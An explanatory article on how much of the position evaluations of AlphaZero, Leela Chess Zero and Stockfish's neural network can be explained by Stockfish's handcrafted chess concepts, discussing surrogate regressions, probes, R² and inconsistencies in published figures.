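# How much of a superhuman chess engine's position evaluation can be explained by concepts humans have named

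## The network's value, Stockfish's terms, and what it means to explain one by the other

A chess engine picks moves by comparing the positions they lead to, using an evaluation function that turns each position into a number. For most of the history of computer chess, programmers wrote that function by hand. They counted the pieces, added points for an active rook or an exposed enemy king, and tuned the weights until the program won more games. In 2017, neural networks began to replace the handwritten functions. A network learns its evaluation from games, without being given a list of terms.

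Engines that combine such a network with a search through possible moves play far better than any human. Over centuries, chess players have named many of the things that make a position good, and programmers have turned many of these concepts into code. Researchers have therefore tried to reconstruct the network's evaluation from the named concepts and examine what is left over. How much they can reconstruct depends a good deal on which evaluation they choose, whose definitions of the concepts they use, and what they count as an explanation.

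### How a network comes to output a value

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, wrote its network as a function with two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position. One part of the network, the policy head, outputs p, a list of probabilities, one per move. Another part, the value head, outputs the value estimate v, a number between −1 and +1. It is the expected result for the side to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The network computes v in one pass, without trying out any moves.

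The input contains very little chess knowledge. It consists of 8×8 grids that mark where each type of piece stood in the last eight positions, plus castling rights, repetitions and move counters. It has no entry for mobility, king safety or the value of a queen. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies a version of the network in which twenty blocks of layers process this input in sequence. Each block outputs 16,384 numbers, called activations, and both heads use the activations of the last block.

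Training alternates between playing and fitting. The network starts with random parameters and plays both sides of a game. Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations 800 times, favours moves to which the network gives a high probability or a high value, and averages the values of the positions it reaches. The program then picks its move according to how often the search visited each one. When the game ends, the result z (−1, 0 or +1) becomes the label for the positions in it, and the fitting step adjusts the parameters to reduce

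(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second pulls the move probabilities towards π, the search's distribution over moves, and the last keeps the parameters θ small.

Because v is trained to minimise squared error, it approximates the mean result of games from a given position. A value of 0.2 could stand for one win and four draws in five games, or for three wins and two losses. The mean is for games AlphaZero plays against itself, with both sides using search. With perfect play every chess position is won, drawn or lost, so an intermediate value is a forecast of how these two players will handle it. The training labels also depend partly on the network. In McGrath and colleagues' training runs, four games in five could end early by resignation, once the network's value gave one side an expected score of 5% or less.

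Leela Chess Zero, a community project, uses the same method. Its networks are now transformers, the architecture that language models use. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines one of them, BT4, which has 15 layers and treats the 64 squares as a sequence of 64 inputs. BT4's policy and value heads share the main body of the network, as in AlphaZero.

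The evidence for superhuman play comes from the network and search combined. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in a 100-game match against Stockfish 8, then one of the strongest engines, but it had a minute per move and searched about 80,000 positions per second. McGrath and colleagues also mean AlphaZero with search when they call it superhuman. Play is weaker without search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that a bot using only Leela's policy network has passed a rating of 2600 in fast games on Lichess, which is far above most amateurs but clearly below the best humans.

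The value head needs a rule for turning values into moves before it can play. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes the usual rule, which evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the move with the best value. This plays better than the policy head alone, but it requires looking one move ahead.

The network's value estimate is one component of a superhuman player, and it can be wrong where the player is right. Silver and colleagues noted that a flexible network may introduce spurious errors, and suggested that these tend to cancel in AlphaZero's search because it averages over many positions. This complicates any attempt to explain the value estimate, because whatever the named concepts fail to predict may be chess insight without a name or just the network's mistakes.

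### Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation

Stockfish is an open-source engine, and volunteers refined its handcrafted evaluation over many years. Silver and colleagues describe the 2016 version as a weighted sum, v = φ(s)·w, where φ(s) is a vector of the position's features and the weights w were tuned both by hand and automatically. McGrath and colleagues used the functions that Stockfish 8 exposes publicly, which are grouped under twelve headings plus a total.

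| Term | What the function scores |
|---|---|
| Material | A set worth for each piece, which changes with the phase of the game |
| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as two bishops against bishop and knight |
| Pawns | Pawn structure: isolated, doubled, backward or connected pawns |
| Knights | Placement, with a bonus for secure advanced squares that a pawn protects |
| Bishops | Placement, with a penalty when pawns stand on the bishop's colour |
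| Rooks | Placement, with a bonus for files free of pawns |
| Queens | Exposure to pins and discovered attacks |
| Mobility | How many squares the pieces attack |
| King safety | Enemy pieces bearing on the king's surroundings, and the pawns sheltering it |
| Threats | Undefended pieces, and pawn advances that would attack something bigger |
| Passed pawns | Pawns with a free run to promotion, worth more the further they have gone |
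| Space | Safe squares for knights and bishops in the centre of one's own side |

Each term comes in several versions. Stockfish computes it for White and for Black and subtracts one from the other, and it does this once with middlegame weights and once with endgame weights. It then blends the two according to how far the game has progressed. Suppose that White's threats are worth 0.60 pawns more than nothing in the middlegame and Black's 0.20, a difference of 0.40, while the endgame difference is only 0.10. If the position counts as three-quarters middlegame, the blended score is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.325. McGrath and colleagues mostly worked with these blended White-minus-Black scores, because they are the ones that go into Stockfish's overall evaluation. (AlphaZero's input always takes the view of the side to move, so they relabelled the two sides as "mine" and "opponent".)

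The sum is linear only at the top level. The king safety term, for instance, depends on the number and type of attackers, the pawn shelter and a penalty for a king on a wing without pawns, so this one term contains a good deal of chess judgement. Stockfish's programmers trusted the sum only in quiet positions, where no capture or check is pending, and used a short search to resolve the others.

Stockfish's terms appeal to researchers as a ready-made list of named chess concepts. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function from the network's input to a number, such as Stockfish's mobility score or "has the bishop pair", which is 1 or 0. A concept defined this way can label any position automatically, and their experiments needed labels for hundreds of thousands of positions, more than any grandmaster could supply. Stockfish's terms also range from nearly trivial to very intricate,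 and a strong engine relied on them to win games. To fill gaps, McGrath and colleagues wrote 116 more concepts, mostly narrower ones such as forks, pins and contested files.

These definitions, however, come from a single program. McGrath and colleagues picked Stockfish 8 because a large body of commentary already compared AlphaZero's play with that version, and they call the choice arbitrary. Another engine, or another version of Stockfish, would define the terms differently, and no grandmaster's assessment matches Stockfish's function exactly either. This matters most for terms that involve judgement. If a network's activations predict Stockfish's threats score badly, the network may not compute threats, or it may compute them and weigh them differently. Any estimate of how much of a network's value human concepts explain therefore applies to one set of formulas for those concepts, and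 a better formula for king safety might well explain more.

Stockfish no longer uses the handcrafted formulas. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced that a small neural network had entered the code on 6 August 2020. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020) records a change that day that limited the network to positions with fairly even material and left the rest to the handcrafted function. Version 12 was the first release with the network. The developers kept the old code, unchanged, until 2023. The project's wiki, as quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, dates the removal to August, but Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023) shows a programmer tidying up after it on 13 July, and a dated code record is more reliable. The release notes for version 16.1 announced the removal. The newest release, Stockfish 19, also evaluates with a neural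 network, and the notes for Stockfish 18 mention training on over 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. A present-day Stockfish score is therefore not an independent human yardstick for Leela. In the experiments on AlphaZero, "Stockfish's evaluation" means the old handcrafted function.

### Measuring an explanation

Most of the evidence comes as a share of variance explained, R². Take a set of positions, a target y for each (say, the value estimate) and a model's prediction ŷ. With ȳ for the mean of the targets,

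R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Suppose four positions have the values −0.6, 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which average to zero, and the model misses each by 0.1. The squared errors add up to 0.04 and the squared distances from the mean to 0.56, which makes R² about 0.93. A model that always predicts the mean has an R² of 0. On positions not used in the fitting, a model can do worse than that, which makes R² negative.

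A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the network's output from concept labels. McGrath and colleagues used

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

where the c's are concept labels, the w's are fitted weights and b is a constant. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to +1, and the value head ends with the same function. Because the model is so plain, a reader can look at its weights and see what a unit of mobility or material adds. The price is that its R² depends on the form of the model as much as on the concepts. A weighted sum has no way to express that a weak king matters more while the queens are on the board, even if both facts are among the labels.

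A probe works in the other direction. It is a small model that predicts a concept label from the activations of one layer, and its R² measures how much of the concept can be read off at that layer. Probes have to be small because a concept label is a function of the position, which is the network's input, so a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the concept itself. A weak probe can show that the network has brought the information into an accessible form.

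A residual is what remains of a target after subtracting a prediction, so the term is ambiguous unless the model and target are specified. Subtracting a surrogate's output from AlphaZero's value leaves the part of that value that the surrogate's concepts did not explain. McGrath and colleagues also study a different residual, where the target is Stockfish 8's total score and the prediction comes from a probe of AlphaZero's activations. This residual is large in positions where the probe could not recover Stockfish's score. Either residual could be mistaken for "what human concepts fail to explain", but the two needn't be large in the same positions.

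### Prediction, decoding and strength

People tend to confuse three questions. A surrogate model tests whether the concepts predict the value, and a probe tests whether the activations predict a concept. Neither shows whether the concept matters for how well the engine plays, which requires games, or at least some test of the moves the engine chooses.

A toy network shows how far prediction and decoding can come apart. Let its last layer have two activations. One, m, is 1 if the side to move is a pawn up and 0 if material is level. The other, b, is 1 if that side has the bishop pair and 0 if it doesn't. The value head computes

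v = 0.3·m + 0·b

A probe for the bishop pair reads b directly and has an R² of 1, but the value v does not depend on b. Giving the side to move a second bishop while keeping m fixed leaves v unchanged.

The surrogate can also be misleading. Suppose half the positions have m = 1, half have b = 1, and m and b are equal in four positions out of five, since a player who has lost a bishop is often behind in material too. The correlation between them is then 0.6, and a surrogate with the bishop pair as its only concept reaches an R² of 0.36. The bishop pair would seem to explain over a third of the value, even though the value doesn't depend on it. Adding m to the surrogate reduces the weight on b to zero, but this works only if someone has thought to include m.

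Something close to the toy case occurs in AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues found that a probe can recover either player's piece count from every layer at every stage of training, even the earliest, before the value head had learned to weigh material. The counts are recoverable because the input shows where the pieces stand. McGrath and colleagues also caution that even when a concept takes real computation, a probe may be detecting something that only accompanies it. Testing whether the network uses the concept would require altering the activations and watching the output, and such a change can push the network into states that no real position produces.

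Variance explained is an even weaker guide to playing strength, partly for an arithmetic reason. Suppose the value estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 over some collection of positions, and king safety accounts for an independent part of it with a standard deviation of 0.05. King safety's share of the variance is then 0.0025 / 0.25, or 1%, and a surrogate without it would fit almost as well. But an engine compares the moves available in one position, and most of those leave the material unchanged. If they differ mainly by a few hundredths in king safety, king safety determines which move the engine plays. A concept can also explain a large share of the variance and matter little to strength, if it does so mostly in positions that any move would win.

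Before Stockfish's programmers deleted the handcrafted evaluation, they tested its effect on playing strength by matching versions of the engine with and without it. In one run of 100,000 games, the version without it won 24,916 and lost 25,592. Across three such runs, the loss came to roughly 2 points of Elo, the usual rating scale, according to the commit message reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. The games measured what the old code still added beside a neural network that already evaluated nearly every position. They don't show how much material, mobility and king safety are worth, since the network may well have had its own way of scoring them.

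## Predicting AlphaZero's and Leela's value from concept labels

The most direct way to measure how much of a network's value estimate human concepts explain is to fit a surrogate model that predicts the estimate from those concepts, then check how closely the two agree. McGrath and colleagues fitted such models to AlphaZero in a 2021 preprint and a 2022 journal article, which use the same method but differ slightly in their accounts of the results. In both, they track each concept's weight in the surrogate as the network trains, but they don't report how well the surrogate fits.

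### Fitting the surrogate

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 human games at random from the ChessBase database, computed concept labels for every position in them and removed duplicates. They fitted the surrogate on 100,000 of the remaining positions and set aside 30,000 for testing. AlphaZero's training used no human games, so some of these positions might rarely arise in its own play.

They then ran the positions through a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training, and recorded its value estimate v for each position. The surrogate predicted this value from the position's concept labels c alone, as v̂ = tanh(w·c + b).

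McGrath and colleagues fitted the weights w and the constant b by minimizing the sum of |v − v̂| over the fitting positions. They repeated this for a series of checkpoints, from the untrained network up to one million training steps. The labels don't depend on the network, so if a weight changes between two checkpoints by more than sampling noise, the network's values must have changed.

The target is the network's own output, including its mistakes. A surrogate that predicted game results better than AlphaZero's network would still be a poor fit if it disagreed with the network.

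The fit minimises absolute error, whereas R² uses squared error, and the two can favour different models. Suppose four positions have identical concept labels and values of 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, where the last has a mating attack that no label captures. The surrogate has to give all four the same value. Minimising squared error gives the mean, 0.275, which is wrong for all of them. Minimising absolute error gives the median, 0.1, which is about right for three and far too low for the fourth. Weights from an absolute-error fit therefore describe typical positions well but largely ignore exceptional ones, which contribute a lot of the variance. On the positions used for fitting, a model fitted this way can never have a higher R² than the same model fitted by squared error, and it will usually have a lower one.

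### Piece counts

The first surrogate's only inputs were the differences between the side to move and the opponent in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Tomašev and colleagues had used a similar list in 2020, in work on AlphaZero and chess variants. McGrath and colleagues fitted the model only on positions where at least one of these differences was nonzero. When all five are zero, the prediction is the constant tanh(b), so the position provides no direct information about the value of a piece.

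If the weight on a pawn is 0.2, the weight on a rook is 1.0, and b is zero, a player who is one pawn up gets tanh(0.2), or about 0.20. A player who is a rook up gets about 0.76, and one who is a rook and a pawn up gets about 0.83. The extra pawn adds only 0.07 for a player already a rook up because tanh flattens as its input grows. This fits chess, where an extra pawn matters less once the game is mostly decided. The pieces still add linearly inside the tanh, so the weights can serve as piece values. McGrath and colleagues divided each weight by the pawn's weight, which makes the rook in this example worth five pawns.

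In the trained network, the ratios were close to the values beginners learn, which are three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. They settled there after about 128,000 training steps, roughly an eighth of the way through the run.

This is good evidence that the network weights material roughly as people do, but much weaker evidence about how much of the value estimate material explains. The ratios would look the same whether piece counts accounted for nearly all of the value's variation or only a small part, provided the rest was unrelated to the counts. Dividing by the pawn's weight also removes the scale, so the normalised figures don't show how far one extra pawn moves the value.

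The five counts describe material only crudely. The model gives a second bishop the same value as the first, although players generally think a pair of bishops is worth more than twice as much as one. It also gives each piece the same value in the opening as in the endgame.

### Six Stockfish terms

The second surrogate used six of Stockfish 8's scores: material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, threats and space. McGrath and colleagues took the versions that blend middlegame and endgame weights and divided each score by its standard deviation. Each weight therefore shows how much the input to tanh changes when a score changes by one standard deviation, regardless of the score's original units.

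For example, a surrogate might give material a weight of 0.8 and king safety a weight of 0.2. Suppose a position's material score is one standard deviation in favour of the side to move, its king safety score is two standard deviations against that side, and the other terms are zero. The surrogate then computes 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and predicts tanh(0.4), about 0.38.

The material term here is a single total in which Stockfish has fixed what a queen is worth relative to a rook, whereas the first surrogate used five separate counts. This surrogate can only scale the total up or down, so it can't adjust if AlphaZero values the pieces a little differently.

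The two versions of the paper describe the course of training as follows.

| Term | Preprint | Journal article |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Weight rises from about 16,000 steps | Significantly different from zero at 2,000 steps |
| King safety, threats, mobility | Weights rise from about 32,000 steps | Significant only past 8,000 steps, substantial from 32,000 |
| Space | Late and small | Significant at 2,000 steps |
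| Imbalance | Slightly negative | Small weight at 32,000 steps, soon back to about zero |

Most of the differences arise because the two versions define a concept's arrival differently. The preprint by McGrath and colleagues describes when a weight becomes noticeable. The journal article uses the point at which a weight is distinguishable from zero at 95% confidence, based on three training runs with three samples from each. A tiny weight can pass that test if it is steady, which is probably why material arrives at 2,000 steps in one account and at 16,000 in the other. Space is harder to reconcile. It may have had a small, stable weight from early on that never grew much, which would roughly fit both descriptions. In both accounts, material comes first among the terms that end up mattering, and king safety, threats and mobility follow at around 32,000 steps.

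In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), Hammersborg and Strümke suggested why networks might learn material first. They trained small networks by self-play on 4×5 and 6×6 boards and used probes to track four yes/no concepts. On the smaller board, material advantage became readable from the activations early in training. They argued that even a player who moves almost at random benefits from having more pieces, since more pieces control more squares and give a better chance of winning. Material is therefore a good predictor of the result even among very weak players.

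The same reasoning plausibly applies to concepts that gained weight later in training, such as king safety. The value estimate predicts the results of games between recent copies of the network, and McGrath and colleagues updated the copies that generate those games every 1,000 steps. An exposed king is a liability only against an opponent who can attack it, so while AlphaZero was too weak to do that, king safety would have had little effect on who won. On this view, a concept's weight at an early checkpoint measures how much it mattered in games between players of that strength, which may be quite different from how much it matters in good chess.

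As a separate check, Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007 and a co-author of the paper, studied games between versions of the network at 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 training steps before he had seen the other results. The 32,000-step version won all 100 of its games against the 16,000-step version, and Kramnik attributed this to material, which the weaker version misjudged in complicated positions. The 64,000-step version then beat the 32,000-step version 79 times and lost once. Kramnik saw king safety as the main difference between these two, since the older version launched attacks that didn't work and underestimated the attacks against it.

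His order matches the order of the weights, and he reached it by watching play, not by regression. This is only loose confirmation, because he also thought the 64,000-step version was somewhat stronger in every respect, and one expert's impression can't cleanly separate better king safety from better chess in general.

The weights may also grow partly because the network becomes more confident, which moves its values away from 0 and towards −1 and +1. If every value went from tanh(x) to tanh(2x), all six weights would double without any concept becoming more important relative to the others. This effect can't explain a weight that starts at zero and becomes substantial, but it could explain some of the later growth. Dividing by the pawn's weight removes the effect for the piece counts, but the six Stockfish weights have no such correction.

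Imbalance, Stockfish's score for combinations such as the bishop pair, is the exception, with a slightly negative weight. This doesn't necessarily mean that having two bishops lowers AlphaZero's evaluation. Material and imbalance both depend on which pieces are left, so a surrogate that includes both can give one a small negative weight to compensate for giving the other too much. The near-zero weight also fits the probing results. Probes can predict imbalance from the network's early layers but not from the last layer, which feeds the value head. McGrath and colleagues take this as consistent with imbalance playing no direct role in the evaluation. That seems a fair reading for Stockfish's formula, though AlphaZero's evaluation may well reward the bishop pair in a way that the formula doesn't capture.

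The weights are also averages over training runs, and separate runs can favor different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main third moves that many strong players consider equally good. One AlphaZero run gave the pawn move 3…a6 a probability of 89% and the knight move 3…Nf6 about 5%, while another gave them 2% and 93%. These probabilities come from the policy head. The two moves presumably lead to positions with almost the same value, so a regression on values would barely reflect the difference between runs.

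### The missing percentage

McGrath and colleagues give no R² or test error for the value regression in the text or figure captions of either version of their paper, so they do not state what share of AlphaZero's value their concepts explain. The R² figures they do report are for their probes. Their closest statement about fit is that Stockfish's material score is "strongly indicative" of the network's assessment, which they support by pointing to the regression weights.

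The weights alone don't determine the percentage. Leave out the tanh for simplicity and suppose a least-squares fit. With each term divided by its standard deviation, the variance of the surrogate's predictions is

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ rᵢⱼ

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between terms i and j, and R² is this sum divided by the variance of v. Take two terms with weights 0.3 and 0.1. If they are uncorrelated, the sum is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. If v has a standard deviation of 0.5, its variance is 0.25 and R² is 40%. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the same weights give 62.5%. If the two terms have a correlation of 0.5, the sum rises to 0.13, and the first figure becomes 52%. A reader who had the exact weights would still need the correlations and the spread of the values.

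Outsiders can't compute the missing number either. McGrath and colleagues wrote that it would be technically infeasible to share AlphaZero's code, its weights or the data they generated from its activations.

### Concepts outside the regression

The paper reports no percentage, and a percentage from its surrogate would have covered only half of Stockfish's headings. The surrogate has no term for passed pawns, pawn structure, or the placement of knights, bishops, rooks and queens. McGrath and colleagues had labels for all of these and for the 116 concepts they wrote themselves, and used them in the probing experiments.

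Passed pawns are probably the most serious omission. For example, in an endgame with White to move, each side might have only a king and one pawn, with the white pawn one step from promotion and the black pawn still on its starting square. White is about to get a queen and should win easily, so a good value estimate is close to +1. The surrogate would predict somewhere near 0, because material is level, there are no knights, bishops, rooks or queens whose mobility could count, and the other terms contribute little. The piece-count model also misses passed pawns, and its fitting set excluded positions like this one.

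Leaving out terms also affects the weights of the remaining ones. A side with more pawns is more likely to have a passed pawn, so the weight on material probably includes some of the value of passed pawns. It would then overstate what material contributes by itself, much as the bishop pair got credit for an extra pawn in the toy network.

In a least-squares fit, adding a concept can't lower R² on the positions used for fitting, so the share explained by the six terms would be a minimum for what all twelve could explain in a model of this form. It is not known how much more the full set would explain. Some of what the six terms leave unexplained may be beyond any of Stockfish's terms. When McGrath and colleagues probed for Stockfish's total score, many of the largest errors came from positions where a queen was about to be captured in an exchange, and a surrogate that uses only static terms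 would probably also have large errors on those positions.

### Leela and other open networks

Leela's networks are public, so anyone can run the regression on them, but most published work has addressed other questions. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, named the lack of open access to models like AlphaZero as an obstacle. They repeated the concept detection on large open-source chess networks of comparable strength and got results similar to AlphaZero's. This makes it more likely that AlphaZero's way of encoding chess is typical of strong self-taught networks, and it gives some reason to expect that a surrogate fitted to Leela would have similar weights. It doesn't show what share of the value the concepts explain.

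The same paper introduces a second method, which controls how much of the input reaches the network to identify the information the network used for a given output. It produces a picture of the board with the relevant parts highlighted. This can show that the network relied on the squares around the king, but not whether it used them as Stockfish's king safety formula does or how much they contributed compared with material.

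*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) does use Stockfish 8's terms on Leela, and follows McGrath and colleagues in how it defines them. But it applies them to Leela's moves. Each layer of the network yields a probability for every legal move, and the study computes how much a Stockfish term would change, on average, if the layer's probabilities picked the move:

Σₘ p(m) · [c(after m) − c(before)]

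If a layer gives 70% probability to a move that raises the mobility score by 0.2 and 30% to a move that lowers it by 0.1, the expected change is 0.14 − 0.03 = 0.11. Comparing layers shows whether later ones shift towards moves that gain mobility or towards other moves, such as those that protect the king.

This gives some evidence of which concepts Leela's preferred moves tend to improve, but it doesn't measure how much of the value estimate the concepts predict. A good move often improves several terms at once, and it may improve mobility only as a side effect of winning a piece. The expected change also doesn't measure how much of the difference between two positions' values comes from mobility.

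No published study seems to report how much of the variance in Leela's value estimate a set of concept labels explains. AlphaZero's regression weights can't answer this for Leela, because the Leela network BT4 is a transformer, while McGrath and colleagues studied an older convolutional design, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring squares. Two networks could also have the same weights on all six terms and differ in how much else affects their values. The regression would take little work, since Stockfish 8's source code and large collections of human games are also public.

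## Comparing Stockfish's neural network with the handcrafted evaluation it replaced

Stockfish, unlike AlphaZero and Leela, has a published figure for how much of its neural network's evaluation human concepts explain. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) fitted a weighted sum of the old handcrafted terms to the network's score and found that the terms explain slightly less than half of the score's variance. However, a table in the same paper implies a figure closer to three quarters, and the two figures can't both describe the same regression. They used Stockfish 14.1, which still contained both evaluations, so one program could score the same position either way without search.

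### Two evaluations in one engine

Stockfish's network has to be fast. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) reports that the engine processes about 50 million positions per second with the network, against 40,000 for Leela. Each input to the network is a yes/no entry for a combination of a piece, its square and the square of a king, such as "my king is on g1 and an enemy knight is on f4". Stockfish 14 has 45,056 of these inputs for each side, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. One wide layer condenses them into several hundred numbers, and one of eight small sub-networks, chosen by the number of pieces on the board, turns those into a score. Part of the wide layer's output also goes straight into the score, which the developers added to improve scoring when the two sides have different material.

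The training labels differ from AlphaZero's too. AlphaZero's value head learned from the results of its own games, whereas Stockfish's network was trained on evaluations of positions at moderate search depth, according to Stockfish's 2020 announcement. For Stockfish 14, the Leela team supplied billions of training positions, according to the Chessprogramming wiki.

The handcrafted evaluation in Stockfish 14.1 is the sum of thirteen terms. Twelve have the same headings as in Stockfish 8. The thirteenth, "winnable", scales the score down in endings that are hard to win, such as those where the two sides' bishops move on opposite colours. Winnable depends on the other twelve because the terms must add up to the final score. If the other twelve add up to +2.00 pawns in such an ending and the evaluation cuts this to +0.50, winnable is −1.50.

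Pálsson and Björnsson drew 100,000 positions at random from a dataset Leela had generated. For each position they computed the thirteen terms and both static scores, then fitted each score to the terms by ordinary least squares, which minimises squared error. McGrath and colleagues had minimised absolute error for AlphaZero because squared error made their piece weights too low. Pálsson and Björnsson tried both and found that squared error lowered the piece values only slightly.

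### Half of the variance, or three quarters

The regression reached an R² of 0.497 for the network's score and 0.999 for the handcrafted score. The latter is expected because the handcrafted score is the sum of the terms.

Pálsson and Björnsson called the surrogate's R² of 0.497 a relatively low fidelity and concluded that the two evaluations disagree considerably. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson rounded the result to "approximately 50%" and cited it as evidence that the network contains a substantial amount of human-explainable knowledge. Both descriptions seem fair. The surrogate's scores correlate well with the network's, at about 0.70, but its typical error is 71% of the standard deviation of the network's scores. If that standard deviation were two pawns, the surrogate would typically be off by 1.4 pawns, which is often the difference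 between a winning position and a level one.

Some of the unexplained half must make the evaluation more accurate. Stockfish gained about 80 Elo when it adopted the network, even though the network slowed the search, and merely adding random errors to the handcrafted score would have made the engine weaker. The network could in principle have gained by weighting the same thirteen terms better, but programmers had tuned those weights for years, so further tuning would probably have added little.

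Pálsson and Björnsson then estimated each term's Shapley share, the average amount it adds to R² over the possible orders of adding terms to the model. The last column below shows each of the network's shares divided by their total.

| Term | Share, handcrafted score | Share, network score | Part of the network's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 | 55% |
| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 | 25% |
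| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 | 7% |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 | 5% |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 | 3% |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 | 3% |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 | 1% |
| The other six together | 0.026 | 0.009 | 1% |
| Sum | 1.000 | 0.749 | 100% |

The Shapley shares in the handcrafted column add up to 1.000, close to the R² of 0.999. The shares in the network column add up to 0.749, but the R² for the network was 0.497. Shapley shares should add up to the R² of the full model, because the gains from adding the thirteen terms one at a time add up to that R² in any order. Estimating the shares from a sample of orders therefore can't produce a gap this large. Confusing R² with the correlation doesn't explain the gap either, since the correlation is 0.705.

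The two numbers therefore probably come from different fits, perhaps on different positions or with a different treatment of extreme scores. The handcrafted column can't help decide between them, since its R² would be close to 1 on any set of positions. Pálsson's summary of the study repeats both the "approximately 50%" and the table of shares without reconciling them. He also lists a public repository with the code, so rerunning it could settle the matter. Until then, the shares are best treated as a rough ranking, and 50% is the better figure to quote because the caption explicitly gives it as the regression's R².

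Because of this gap, the network column's total is a quarter smaller than the handcrafted column's. Material makes up nearly the same fraction of the explained part in both, 55% for the network and 57% for the handcrafted score. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on material, but its lower share there (0.412 against 0.573) mostly reflects the smaller total. The clear changes are in winnable, which rises from 15% of the explained part in the handcrafted score to 25% in the network, and king safety, which falls from 9% to 3%.

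Even the rise in winnable's share is hard to interpret, because winnable's regression weight is lower for the network than for the handcrafted evaluation. Weights and shares can move in opposite directions when terms are correlated, and winnable is partly computed from the other terms, so some of its share may be due to them.

A regression on piece counts alone, like the one for AlphaZero, gave piece values near the textbook ones for both evaluations. The network's values for knights, bishops, rooks and queens were slightly lower than the handcrafted ones. Pálsson infers that the network values other things more, such as the position and dynamics of the pieces. But the regression expresses every value in pawns, so the lower values could just as well mean that the network scores pawns higher.

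### King safety under the same name

The handcrafted king safety term accounts for 0.086 of the variance in the handcrafted score and 0.019 of the variance in the network's. Pálsson and Björnsson nevertheless concluded that the network does not neglect the king, after looking at positions where the two evaluations favoured opposite sides.

In one position, Black's queen is close to White's king, which has a single pawn nearby, and Black's rook supports the queen from the far end of the board. The handcrafted score favours Black, mainly because of king safety. But White is two pawns ahead and has a pawn two steps from promotion, and the queens face each other, so they can be traded, which would end most of Black's attack. The network's score slightly favours White, which Pálsson and Björnsson judge to be correct. In the other position, White is attacking but Black is three pawns ahead, and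 the network's score again slightly favours the defender. Pálsson and Björnsson found that the handcrafted evaluation often overestimates the danger when a rook or queen can attack the king immediately.

These positions came from a filter for strong disagreement, and the paper includes only two for king safety. They show how the handcrafted term goes wrong, but not how often it does, or how often the network goes wrong instead.

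The low share could arise because the network scores attacks differently. Suppose the handcrafted term subtracts 100 centipawns whenever two enemy pieces attack the king, while the network subtracts them only if the king also has no defender. If half of all positions have such an attack and, independently, half have a defender, the handcrafted penalty applies in half the positions and the network's in a quarter. The correlation between the two penalties is then 0.58, so the handcrafted term explains only a third of the variance in the network's penalty. Both penalties measure king safety, but the network's is better because it accounts for defenders.

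The training labels probably encouraged this. A formula that counts attackers rates an attack as dangerous even if it fails within a few moves, but a search of moderate depth will often find the defence. A network trained on scores from such searches therefore learns to discount these attacks.

A low share could have other causes. The network may score king safety partly through patterns that also raise the mobility or threats terms, and the regression would then credit those terms instead. It may also make king danger depend on which pieces remain, which a weighted sum can't express. The 0.019 doesn't distinguish between these cases. Pálsson suggests changing the handcrafted formula to match the network better, which might also raise the share that human concepts explain.

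### Bishop pairs, open files and doubled pawns

Some of the handcrafted terms are complicated functions, so Pálsson and Björnsson ran another regression on the network's score with simpler labels. They replaced the material term with the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. They also added yes/no labels for whether each side had a pair of bishops, a pair of knights, doubled pawns, isolated pawns, connected rooks or control of an open file, and one for whether the two sides were contesting an open file. They left out the imbalance term because it already rewards the bishop pair, and a linear model would have had to split the credit for it between two labels.

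Other things being equal, the network's score was higher for a side with the bishop pair, control of an open file or connected rooks, and for a side whose opponent had doubled pawns. It was slightly lower for a side with a pair of knights. Among the yes/no labels, doubled pawns had the largest weights, followed by control of an open file. White's and Black's versions of each label got separate weights, which came out similar in size and opposite in sign. The regression did not require this symmetry, so the weights are probably not just noise.

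The bishop pair result may help explain why Stockfish's imbalance term got a weight near zero in the AlphaZero regression. The imbalance term also has a smaller share in Stockfish's network than in the handcrafted score, but a plain yes/no label for the bishop pair gets a positive weight. The network can therefore score the bishop pair positively without following the imbalance formula closely. AlphaZero may do the same, although nobody seems to have run the regression with the yes/no label on it.

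The regression controls only for the labels it includes, so its estimate for an open file may reflect the effect of better-developed pieces, which the labels don't cover. Pálsson and Björnsson report no R² for the regression, so it's unclear whether the plainer labels explain more or less than the thirteen terms.

### Standing in for AlphaZero and Leela

The 50% figure is for a small network that outputs centipawns, and there are good reasons not to apply it to AlphaZero's or Leela's value estimate.

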